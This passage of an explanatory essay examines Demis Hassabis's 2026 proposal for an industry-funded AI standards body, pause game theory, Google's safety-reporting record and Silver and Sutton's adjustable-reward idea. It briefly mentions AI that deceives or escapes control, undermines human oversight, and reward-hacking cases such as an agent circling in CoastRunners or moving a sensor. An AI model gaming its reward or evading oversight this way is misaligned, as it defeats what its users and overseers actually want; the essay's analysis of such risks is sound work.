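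Even good secret tests have a statistical limit. If Heron's true failure rate is p, the chance that it does nothing dangerous in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n clean trials the testers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean trials, that limit is 3 in 10,000. If the public then has 100 million conversations a day with Heron, it could still do something dangerous up to about 30,000 times a day. This calculation also makes the generous assumption that the trials resemble the public's conversations.

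Suppose the testers find that Heron gives a beginner real help with making a pathogen. During the voluntary stage, Larch can release the model anyway. Hassabis expects that stage to be short. He writes that once the tests have proved "effective and robust", formalisation "could quickly follow". Larch would then have to fix Heron and pass the tests before deploying it in the US market, though it could presumably still launch in other countries.

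After release, Larch would work with the body on any critical vulnerabilities that were found. Larch can patch Heron or switch it off if it runs only on Larch's servers, but can do neither once it has published the weights. The safety of an open model therefore depends almost entirely on the test before release.

This process leaves a large gap because it doesn't cover what Larch does with Heron before submitting it. The compulsory test would be a condition for deployment in the US market, but Larch's own researchers could be using Heron for months beforehand, including to design its successor. In the essay, Hassabis lists control of "recursively self-improving systems", meaning AI that helps to build better AI, among the coming problems. That danger begins inside the laboratory, and a test before deployment would not help much if an accident happened there first. An inspector with access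 to training runs would be closer to what he needs.

Hassabis supports a slowdown only if the Frontier Labs coordinate it, and the body's last and most unusual power may be his answer to that condition. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among them. Competitors who privately agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law, so a coordinator under federal oversight would be useful. He doesn't say what evidence would trigger a slowdown, who would vote on it, or whether a company could refuse. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) sets the proposal beside "Plan A", a blueprint by some influential researchers for international coordination to delay superintelligence. Unlike Plan A, Hassabis's plan treats delay as an emergency measure.

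Hassabis has also changed the order of work since 2023, when he wanted to start with a scientific panel and add inspectors last. He now puts testing first and hopes that the results will grow into shared international standards. This plan is faster because one government can act sooner than a hundred. But tests need a scientific basis, and he said at Stanford that the science isn't settled. The body would therefore have to do much of the research that he once wanted to finish before inspections began.

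### Amodei's alternative, and the question of capture

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for binding regulation by an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. Axios found that he and Hassabis broadly agree that Washington should regulate them, "differing mainly on who holds the authority".

The FAA is a government agency, and a manufacturer can't put a new type of airliner into service in the United States until it has shown that the design meets the standards and the agency has certified it. An FAA for AI would have this kind of power from the start, while Hassabis's body would gain it only after its tests had been shown to work. An FAA for AI would also take longer to create, because Congress would have to pass a law and the agency would have to hire experts on government salaries. Hassabis told Axios he wanted his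 body operating within months, ideally before the end of 2026. But FINRA's authority over brokers comes from federal law, and Hassabis's body would almost certainly need a law too before its tests could be compulsory.

The usual objection to a FINRA for AI is that the companies would pay for their own oversight. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a body that the labs would fund and that would vet their models. Economists call the danger regulatory capture, which means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Even without bribery, the labs could threaten to cut the budget, testers could hope for jobs at the companies they test, and the companies would help to write the early tests. In August, Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026) described Google as trying to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google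 might also gain from anything that delayed its rivals.

The history of finance gives the objection some support. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest Ponzi scheme ever discovered, had been a vice-chairman of FINRA's predecessor. But the SEC, a government agency that doesn't depend on brokers for funding in that way, also missed the fraud, despite receiving detailed warnings about Madoff for years. Similarly, in aviation, the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because Boeing had the expertise. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

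So capture depends on more than whether a regulator is publicly owned or funded by industry. Regulators in both sectors failed when they lacked the expertise to check what companies told them, or the will to use it. Hassabis's plan is good on expertise, since he wants a well-paid staff with its own computers and secret tests. It is vaguer on independence. The essay doesn't specify whether the money would come from a levy that the law fixed for several years at a time, which would be much safer, or from contributions that companies could withdraw.

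A board full of Turing Award winners wouldn't settle the matter. Some have worked for the laboratories, as Richard Sutton did for DeepMind. They also disagree, Hassabis told Perrigo, about whether AI will tend to deceive people and escape their control. If a test result were ambiguous, a board that fairly represented expert opinion might split evenly over whether to block the model.

A separate standards body might survive a change of favour in Washington better than the obvious alternative, a strengthened Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center, an office in the Commerce Department, has tested models since the Biden administration. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) pointed out that Trump's June order gave it no role. The order assigned the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. Their benchmarking process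 is classified and concerns cyber abilities, while a separate body could also test for biological risks and deceptive behaviour.

### Foreign models, open models and old ones

Hassabis wants the rules to cover every Frontier-class model, open or closed, whatever its country of origin. Otherwise the burden would fall only on the most careful developers.

The United States has power over foreign companies that want American customers, but little over anyone else. If a Chinese developer posted a frontier model's weights online for free, an American rule could stop US cloud companies from offering the model and large businesses from using it. It couldn't stop a hacker, in the US or abroad, from downloading it. If the model helps people make weapons, downloads by hackers matter most.

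Foreign developers would also have to trust the examiner. A Chinese company would be handing its unreleased model to a body that works with American nuclear weapons laboratories, and few American companies would accept the same arrangement in reverse. The July plan would also give no vote to most of the people AI affects, although Hassabis told Axios in 2025 that AI was too important for one set of people to work on alone and that people who feel its effects should have a say in how companies deploy it.

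Hassabis replies that an American body is only a starting point for international standards. A similar approach worked in aviation. For decades regulators around the world largely relied on the FAA's judgement of American aircraft, because they respected its competence and it saved them work. That trust broke down after the second 737 MAX crash. China grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and foreign regulators then insisted on checking it for themselves. An American standard for AI could spread in the same way if other countries could see that the tests were sound. Joint testing with foreign institutes from the start would help, and wouldn't require a treaty.

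The exemption for models below the frontier raises a different problem. It protects students and small companies from an expensive process, which is sensible while their models are weak, but the thresholds are supposed to keep pace with AI's progress. Suppose that in 2026 only the world's three best models, all Frontier-class, can help a beginner make a pathogen. By 2028 the thresholds have risen, and a small company releases an open model as capable as those three were. The new model is exempt because it is well behind the frontier, but it is just as useful to a terrorist. This is almost exactly the situation that Hassabis warned Axios about. The solution, which his text would allow but doesn't require, is to keep fixed limits for dangerous abilities and let only the general thresholds rise.

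He also expects companies to want the "Frontier" label, which he called a "prestige kind of asset", and they probably would. But a company gets the label for building a sufficiently capable model, whether or not the model passes the safety tests, so the prestige encourages the race he wants to calm down. It would make more sense to give a label for passing the tests.

### What existed by December 2026

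The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan is the part most like what the government was already doing. His essay of 14 July proposes a voluntary review of up to 30 days, the same limit as in Trump's order of 2 June. An earlier version of the order had allowed 90 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that Politico called the cut the AI industry's "latest victory" against heavier federal oversight.

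There is a decent case for making the tests voluntary at first, because nobody yet knows which ones predict real harm. A badly designed compulsory test would block safe models and certify dangerous ones, while a trial period would let testers find their mistakes with less harm. But Hassabis sets no date for the trial to end and names nobody to decide when the tests are good enough. If the companies had a say in that decision, they would have a reason to keep finding faults in the tests.

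The government's order gave officials 60 days to finalise a voluntary framework, and the deadline passed on 1 August without a public announcement, according to TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology news site. Unlike Hassabis's plan, the framework applied only to closed models, so it left out the open ones that worried him. On 9 September a group of advocates wrote to Trump, objecting that the framework was confidential and asking the administration to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They were right to object, because outsiders can't tell whether a secret test is strict, or whether officials apply it equally to a company they like and one they are in dispute with. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because published test questions soon become useless and a few results would be dangerous to print, but officials could publish the rules and whether each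 model passed.

On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, agreeing to a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

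This is much less than Hassabis proposed. In his plan, outside auditors would assist a central body that set the tests. The accord creates no such body, and each company hires its own auditors. A company can replace an auditor it dislikes, so it has more influence than it would have over an AI version of FINRA. (Arthur Andersen earned large fees from Enron and approved its accounts until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001.) The auditors may still be useful, especially if they can examine companies' internal use of models, which Hassabis's release test would miss. No standards body of the kind he described was operating by 5 December 2026, and there was little sign that one would be by the end of the year, as he had hoped.

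The international route, on the other hand, had reopened a little. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

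- People can get AI to do what they want, notice when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham had spoken with Hassabis and Amodei two days earlier and pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research. He also had the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, publish a letter on the risks. The institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is a problem for any standards body, because testers can fail a model only for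 faults they know how to find.

Within hours, on 1 December Beijing time, Hassabis posted on X endorsing Burnham's statement. 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026) reported that he called human oversight and evolving safety and security standards essential as AI accelerated, both for managing the risks and for realising the benefits. He added that he looked forward to working with governments to find the right balance. In October, he had also spoken of balancing regulation against opportunity, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026).

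Few people in the industry would object to any of that, and in the reported remarks Hassabis did not commit to a treaty, a deadline or a particular test. The statement he was supporting is more demanding. Its independent checks and duty to report incidents would apply to Google DeepMind, and its agreement among G20 members would include both the United States and China. Such an agreement is closer to what he asked for in 2023 than anything in his July plan.

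## Hassabis's conditional support for slowing down, and his company's conduct

Hassabis thinks AI companies, including his own, are moving faster than is safe, yet he has spent years trying to put Google in the lead. He argues that a company that slows down alone achieves little and falls behind. He has said he would support a pause if everyone else took part.

### A pause, if everyone else pauses

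In February 2025 Hassabis told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He made the same complaint in his July 2026 essay, where he warned that progress is "outpacing our understanding of the technology" and made his optimism conditional on having enough "time and space".

Hassabis said at Stanford that he had worried 10 or 15 years earlier that a race would start once enough ambitious people saw how important AI would be. He said it came about because language models learned far more from text alone than he had expected, and the chatbot suddenly gave companies a product they could improve by spending money on it. In McDowell's transcript, he describes two overlapping races, one between companies, for which it is "pretty life or death", and one between the United States and China. Competing companies are tempted to cut their testing short, and he wants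 governments to help stop this "race to the bottom".

Hassabis made his clearest statement about a pause at the World Economic Forum in Davos, in an interview that Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) dates to 20 January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to do the same, and he replied, "I think so."

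In Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, the journalist Robert Wright quotes the rest of the answer. Hassabis next described his long-standing hope for an international CERN for AI, where the best scientists would take the last steps to AGI together. He then said that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use" without worldwide agreement on at least minimum standards. Work would continue under the CERN plan, and minimum standards are much less than a pause. So although he accepted Chang's hypothetical, it is hard to tell from his answer whether he wants companies to stop training bigger models or to continue under shared rules. On a panel with Dario Amodei at the same meeting, he said only that he would prefer "a slightly slower pace", according to a summary by Stellar Moments.

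A protester had asked Hassabis for something very similar four months earlier. On 5 September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old who had worked in AI safety research, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) reproduces his opening statement, in which he said he was supporting Guido Reichstadter, who was already on hunger strike outside Anthropic. Trazzi's one demand was that Hassabis publicly state that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies in the West and China did the same. He told Waite (2025, *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*) that he had looked for something that would make the world better and that Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks.

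At Davos, Hassabis came close to making the statement Trazzi had asked for, though there is no evidence that the strike was the reason. Trazzi had asked for a statement of what DeepMind would do, but Hassabis described what he would advocate. This difference has mattered more since August 2026 because Kavukcuoglu now runs the development of Gemini.

Wright was impressed enough to name Hassabis as the AI leader he would most trust with the planet's future, ahead of Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. But he pointed out that Hassabis's conditional support for slowing down was "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expects all the other companies to agree.

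### Two versions of the race

A small example from game theory shows when a conditional promise like this is worth something. Suppose there are only two laboratories, Ash and Birch, and each must either slow down or race. In each pair of numbers, the first is how good the outcome is for Ash and the second is how good it is for Birch.

| | Birch slows | Birch races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ash slows | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
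| Ash races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both labs slow down, they have time for safety work and each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one slows down, it falls behind and gets 1, while its rival gets 3.

Ash's best choice depends on what it expects Birch to do. If Birch slows, Ash gets 4 by slowing and 3 by racing. If Birch races, Ash gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Let q be the probability Ash assigns to Birch slowing. Ash's expected payoff is 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q from slowing and 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q from racing, so slowing is better whenever q is more than one half. Two labs that trust each other to slow will both do so without anyone forcing them, while two that don't will both race and end up worse off. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

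Trust is harder to achieve with more rivals. Suppose Ash thinks each rival is 90 percent likely to slow, independently of the others, and that a single racer would spoil the pause. With five rivals, the chance that they all slow is 59 percent. With seven, it is 48 percent, and Ash should race.

In this version, an outside body would only have to give the labs reason to trust each other. It could check what each lab's chips are doing and tell the others, without needing to punish anyone.

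Promises alone don't create much trust. Ash gains if Birch slows, whether or not Ash plans to slow too, so a lab that secretly planned to race would also say "I'll slow if you will". The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument in 1990, and it is a more exact form of Wright's complaint. A promise is more convincing if the person making it gives something up. Hassabis could have offered, for instance, to let inspectors see what Google was training in its data centres.

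Suppose instead that a lab that races alone gets 5, perhaps because it captures the whole market, and the other payoffs stay the same. If Birch slows, Ash gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. If Birch races, Ash gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Ash gets one point more by racing whatever Birch does, so even complete trust doesn't help. Both labs race and get 2 each, though they would get 4 each if both slowed. This is the prisoners' dilemma, a term Hassabis used at Stanford, where he said that "a defector has some advantage".

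An outside body would then have to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than one point for racing would be enough, because slowing would become the better choice whatever the other lab did. But if inspectors catch only one racer in four, the penalty has to be more than four points. The standards body that Hassabis proposed could coordinate a slowdown, which might be enough in the first version, but in the second it would also need a penalty. Exclusion from the American market would hurt most labs badly, but in his essay he applies it to a model that fails a compulsory safety test and doesn't extend it to a lab that keeps training during a slowdown.

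Which version is closer to the truth depends partly on how dangerous racing is. Suppose the 5 leaves out the risk of catastrophe, a catastrophe would be worth 0 to Ash, and slowing together is safe. If racing alone has probability r of causing a catastrophe, it is worth 5(1 − r), which is less than 4 when r is above 20 percent. A lab leader who thinks the risk is higher than that needs only reassurance that rivals will slow down too, while one who thinks it is lower has to be stopped from racing. Hassabis won't put a number on the risk. But if he is right to call the situation a prisoners' dilemma, promises to pause, including his own, wouldn't hold without enforcement.

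### What Google has done

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the company had promised to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks, and to explain what part outsiders such as governments played in testing them. TIME reported what followed. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said that the model was an "experimental" release and that a report would follow when it was ready for full launch. But Google had already given it to all its free users, saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". Google published a model card, which describes a model and its tests, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. It added the details on 28 April, reporting "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioning outside testers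 without naming them.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise. In their open letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), they asked Hassabis to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for safety reports, and say who tested each model and when. A spokesperson told Nolan (*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, 2025) that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that the British government's AI Security Institute was among its testers. But Google admitted to TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

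Google has a technical defence on the timing, because the Seoul commitments set no deadline for a safety report. Its defence on government testing is much weaker. It had promised to explain what part governments played, but it did not answer journalists' questions about this and confirmed the institute's role only in August. Under the plan Hassabis published a year later, testers could have had the model for up to 30 days before its release.

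Some of Google's rivals did no better. TIME noted that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released that July, and that OpenAI published its report on Deep Research 22 days after releasing the tool. Google was part of a pattern that, from outside, looked like a race to the bottom.

When Hassabis joined Google, he got it to pledge that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military purposes, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. In 2018, after its staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. That year Hassabis also joined more than 2,400 people in the field in pledging not to work on autonomous weapons, according to a column in Business Standard.

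On 4 February 2025 Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance. Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson, when asked about this, referred reporters to a blog post by Hassabis and James Manyika that didn't mention the promises. In that post, Google's *Responsible AI*, they wrote that democracies should lead in AI. They replaced the ban with a case-by-case judgement of whether the benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks", consistent with widely accepted principles of international law.

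Hassabis defended the change in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that Google's values hadn't changed but the world had. He argued that much of the technology was now a commodity, since many companies, including Chinese ones, had capable models. He also said that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google had a duty to help "where we are uniquely suited". These two arguments conflict, because a company that sells a commodity is rarely uniquely suited to help. He was more convincing about defending people against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks, but Google's 2018 principles had already explicitly allowed cybersecurity work with the military. He said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though some countries were building them and "that's just a reality".

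Fortune (2026) reported in May that workers in Google DeepMind's London office were seeking union recognition, which would cover around 1,000 people, and that their demands included restoring the commitment on weapons and surveillance.

Military work is a separate question from the pace of research, and someone could consistently favour both arming democracies and a worldwide pause. But the episode shows how briefly a voluntary promise can last, since Google kept this one for less than seven years and needed no one's permission to withdraw it. Hassabis cited rival models and a more hostile world, which would put the same pressure on a promise to pause.

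In the post that dropped its weapons promise, Google also announced a new version of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's own rules for dangerous abilities, first published in May 2024. The framework sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Google tests its models for signs that they are approaching a level. If they are, it has to plan better safeguards against misuse and tighter security to prevent theft of the weights. The February 2025 version also covers AI that deliberately undermines human control. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This is an improvement because it covers a danger that the release tests in Hassabis's plan would miss.

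The framework's weakness is that Google writes the rules and decides whether it has followed them. Google had made a stronger promise at Seoul, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds. That promise didn't depend on what other developers did, but in the February 2025 framework Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Hassabis's condition at Davos applied only to a pause, but Google had already attached much the same condition to ordinary precautions.

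### The charge of inconsistency

Denys Sheremet, who joined Trazzi's hunger strike on its third day, told Waite that Hassabis had said everyone might die because of the technology he was developing. Sheremet thought that "if you say something like that, your actions match". Hassabis has never said this so bluntly, but he signed the extinction statement.

Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, says that AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing models until the public took to ChatGPT, after which "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of the biography, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and complained that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". That would have been around the spring of 2023, when Hassabis also signed the extinction statement.

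The charge fails logically, because in a prisoners' dilemma a person can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race as long as nobody else slows down. But a person who only wanted to win would also race, so Google's racing is very weak evidence of what Hassabis wants.

His defenders can also argue that having a careful lab at the frontier does some good. Such a lab can study the newest systems, set an example for its rivals and influence governments, and they can argue that less careful companies would take its place if it dropped out. Officials in both Washington and London certainly listen to Hassabis.

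But having access doesn't mean having influence. Better evidence for the defence would be a model that Google held back even though doing so significantly hurt its business, a precaution that rivals copied, or a binding law that Hassabis helped to pass and that applied to Google too. The charge would be stronger if Google lobbied against such a law, cut its testing short after a rival's launch, or raised one of its capability levels just as a model was about to reach it. By this standard, the Gemini 2.5 Pro release counts against the defence, because Google followed the industry's habits when it could have improved them.

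The defence must also account for the rivals that a careful lab attracts. Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, to reach AGI first. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, which they meant to be more careful still. All of these founders could say it was better to be at the frontier than to leave it to others, and together they made the race more crowded.

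Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours and spoke to about 100 other people, told an audience that he was "very confident" Hassabis's values were good, Fortune (2026) reported in April. Some of Hassabis's conduct supports this judgment. DeepMind gave away AlphaFold's predictions for 200 million proteins, which he thinks could have been worth billions of dollars.

Mallaby is much less sure that good values are enough. The Council on Foreign Relations, where he is a senior fellow, quotes him asking of Hassabis, "He wants to do good, but can he be good?" He compares Hassabis to Robert Oppenheimer, who created the atom bomb but couldn't control its use. The Wire's review lists the failed governance experiments that Mallaby documents, including the independent panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work and Hassabis's dream of a CERN for AI.

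The military pledge that Hassabis won from Google belongs on that list. If he couldn't stop Google from abandoning it, he has less influence than the defence assumes. If he agreed with the decision, as he says he did, he still has to explain why his other commitments would hold under the same competition.

Competition is also a much better excuse for some of Google's conduct than for the rest. A lab that stopped training new models for a year would probably lose its place, so one would expect Google to keep building them even if the people running it would rather slow down. Publishing a safety report on the day of release, or naming the outside testers, would do very little to weaken a lab's position. Google said it had already run its safety tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro before letting the public use it, so it could have kept its promise without slowing down.

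## Silver and Sutton's proposal for rewards that users can adjust

Hassabis is confident that researchers can find a safe way to build AGI, but he hasn't said what it would be. Silver, then Google DeepMind's vice-president of reinforcement learning, offered part of an answer in April 2025 in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which he wrote with Sutton. They predicted that agents would soon learn mainly from their own continuing interaction with the world. They proposed that such an agent's reward function should change in response to its user's feedback, so that people could correct a bad reward while the agent was still learning.

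The paper is an eight-page argument with no equations or experiments. It is a preprint of a chapter for *Designing an Intelligence*, an MIT Press book edited by George Konidaris that had not appeared by late April 2026, according to rustj's *The Shape of the Ask*. Silver also described his vision of an "era of experience" in an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025). The company declined to add anything when a reporter contacted it for VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*, so it is safest to treat the proposal as the two researchers' view, not company policy.

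### Why human data sets a ceiling

Silver and Sutton think developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. They also think imitation has a limit however much data there is, because a program that learns from what people have written can become competent at many things, but new theorems and materials aren't in the data yet. They say progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", though they cite no measurement.

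Their best example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to see which ones worked. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Developers train chatbots to imitate human writing and also to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano, Legg, Amodei and others developed an early version of this second method in 2017. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, a neural network learned to predict which clip they would prefer, and the agent used those predictions as its reward. Silver and Sutton argue that such ratings usually impose an "impenetrable ceiling", because an agent can't learn a better strategy that its raters don't appreciate.

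That argument implies that an agent is limited to what people can recognise as good, which is often well beyond what they can do themselves. Someone who could never write a good joke can still pick the funnier of two, and a mathematician can check a proof that nobody had managed to find. So Silver and Sutton overstate their case when they later write that agents trained in this way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". The limit does apply when good ideas look bad at first, as AlphaGo's 37th move did.

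### Judging by results

A grounded reward is one that a computer calculates from the measured consequences of an action. Silver and Sutton contrast it with prejudgement, in which a person decides whether an action is good before seeing what it does. These are some of their examples, with the prejudgements filled in:

| Agent | Prejudgement | Grounded reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health assistant | An expert approves the advice | The user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity |
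| Language tutor | A teacher approves the lesson | The student's exam results |
| Materials scientist | A scientist picks the best experiment | Tensile strength in a simulator |
| Cook | A chef reads the recipe | The eater's report on the cake |

People can still supply a grounded reward. In the cake example, the chef and the eater are both human, but only the eater has tasted the cake, so only the eater's judgement is grounded. A patient's report that a headache has gone is also grounded, but the same patient's opinion of a prescription before taking the medicine is a prejudgement.

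A grounded reward can still measure the wrong thing, even though it avoids the mistakes of a judge who has to guess at consequences. In the boat race CoastRunners, the points came directly from the game, but an agent still drove in circles. A tutor could raise exam results by drilling past papers, and an agent rewarded for lower carbon dioxide readings could move the sensor.

Grounded rewards also tend to arrive late. A student may take one exam after a hundred lessons, and the result doesn't show which lessons helped. If the agent has a value function that can estimate from the student's present knowledge how the exam will go, it can learn from each lesson without waiting for the result. Silver and Sutton would also give the agent a world model, which predicts the effects of its actions. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, a health assistant could predict how each would affect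 the user's heart rate and sleep.

### From "reward is enough" to a reward that suits the user

The idea that a reward could drive all this learning goes back to *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), an article by four DeepMind employees. *Reward is enough* proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as ways of getting more reward. A squirrel that only has to avoid hunger must recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. It needs no separate goals for perception, memory and social skill. AlphaZero's reward depended only on winning, and the program learned openings, tactics and endgames by pursuing it.

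On this view, the choice of reward hardly matters for intelligence as long as the world is complicated enough. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to understand the tides, persuade people to help, invent new technology or build a corporation.

They meant the example to be encouraging. But the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a machine imagined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that does enormous harm because its only goal is to make more paperclips. The 2021 article ends by answering common questions about the hypothesis, none of which are about safety.

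The hypothesis has had many critics. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, calls it a "reductio ad lucrum" (a reduction to profit) and traces it to economists' picture of people as selfish maximisers. Silver and colleagues call the claim about powerful agents a conjecture and offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. The hypothesis could therefore be true but of no practical use, for example if an agent needed a billion years of experience.

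On a DeepMind podcast in February 2022, Raia Hadsell, the lab's director of robotics, wondered where a reward that could drive all other learning would come from. Silver thought the question was slightly off the mark and replied that "maybe we can put almost any reward into the system" and amazing things would happen if the environment was complex enough. He said it was fine for some future AIs to control satellites while others sailed boats or played chess. The LessWrong member who transcribed the exchange in *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (2022) found this worrying because it sounded as if Silver "wasn't at all thinking about the risk from misaligned AI".

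By 2025 Silver had turned to Hadsell's question. Silver and Sutton still cite the 2021 hypothesis, but they acknowledge that maximising one fixed reward signal doesn't look like a good way to build a general-purpose system that people can steer. The two positions are compatible, because an agent might become equally capable whether it is rewarded for collecting pebbles or for curing disease, and then use its abilities very differently.

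The newer proposal also depends on the older idea that a reward can represent any goal, which Silver and colleagues call the reward hypothesis. If some of what a user wants can't be expressed as a number to maximise, no amount of adjustment will produce the right reward.

### Two searches, one inside the other

Silver and Sutton describe their mechanism in words. A simple formula makes it easier to follow. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be grounded signals, and give each one a weight w that sets how much it counts. The reward at each moment is

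r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The inner search takes the weights as fixed and looks for the policy that maximises the expected total of r over time. Call that policy π(w), since it depends on the weights. The outer search then looks for the weights that lead to the greatest user satisfaction, S:

choose w to maximise S(π(w))

This arrangement is called bi-level optimisation. The weighted sum is a simplification, since the reward function in the paper could be a neural network that computes a single number from the agent's interactions with its user and from what happens in the environment.

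Suppose a user asks an agent to "improve my fitness". The agent has three signals from the user's watch, for heart, sleep and steps, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. It can choose plan A, which has long walks before dawn, or plan B, which has shorter walks and a regular bedtime. The reward function starts with weights of 0.2 for heart, 0.2 for sleep and 0.6 for steps.

| | Heart | Sleep | Steps | Reward with weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | Reward with weights (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) |
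| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Plan B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The first reward for plan A is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.68. Plan B gets 0.58, so the agent picks plan A. After a few weeks the user is walking a lot but sleeping badly, and is unhappy with the agent, so the outer search changes the weights to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Plan A now gets 0.45 and plan B gets 0.68, so the agent switches to plan B.

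The information that something was wrong came entirely from the user. The agent's reward is 0.68 both before and after the correction, so an engineer who looked only at the reward could not have detected the problem.

A rating alone gives very little of that information, because "unhappy" doesn't show which weight to change. Plan B beats plan A whenever 0.2w₁ + 0.5w₂ is greater than 0.4w₃. Moving the weights two fifths of the way towards the new ones is enough to switch plans, but if the outer search moves them only a fifth of the way, plan A still wins by 0.63 to 0.60. The user then sees no change and gives the same bad rating, so the search might abandon a correct direction. A comment such as "I'm exhausted" would help much more than a low score, which is a good reason to let the reward function take the user's words as input.

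A neural network can also represent preferences that a weighted sum can't. Suppose plan C scores 0.55 for heart, 0.6 for sleep and 0.55 for steps. A user who mainly wants to keep any part of their health from getting too bad would choose it, because its lowest score is 0.55, compared with 0.5 for plan B and 0.3 for plan A. But no set of positive weights ranks plan C first. A mixture of one quarter plan A and three quarters plan B scores at least as well on every signal, so at least one of those two plans always has a higher weighted sum than plan C. By contrast, a reward equal to the lowest of the three signals would rank plan C first.

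The extra flexibility makes the reward harder to inspect, because nobody can read the millions of weights in a neural network and see that the agent is putting too much emphasis on steps, as anyone could with three weights.

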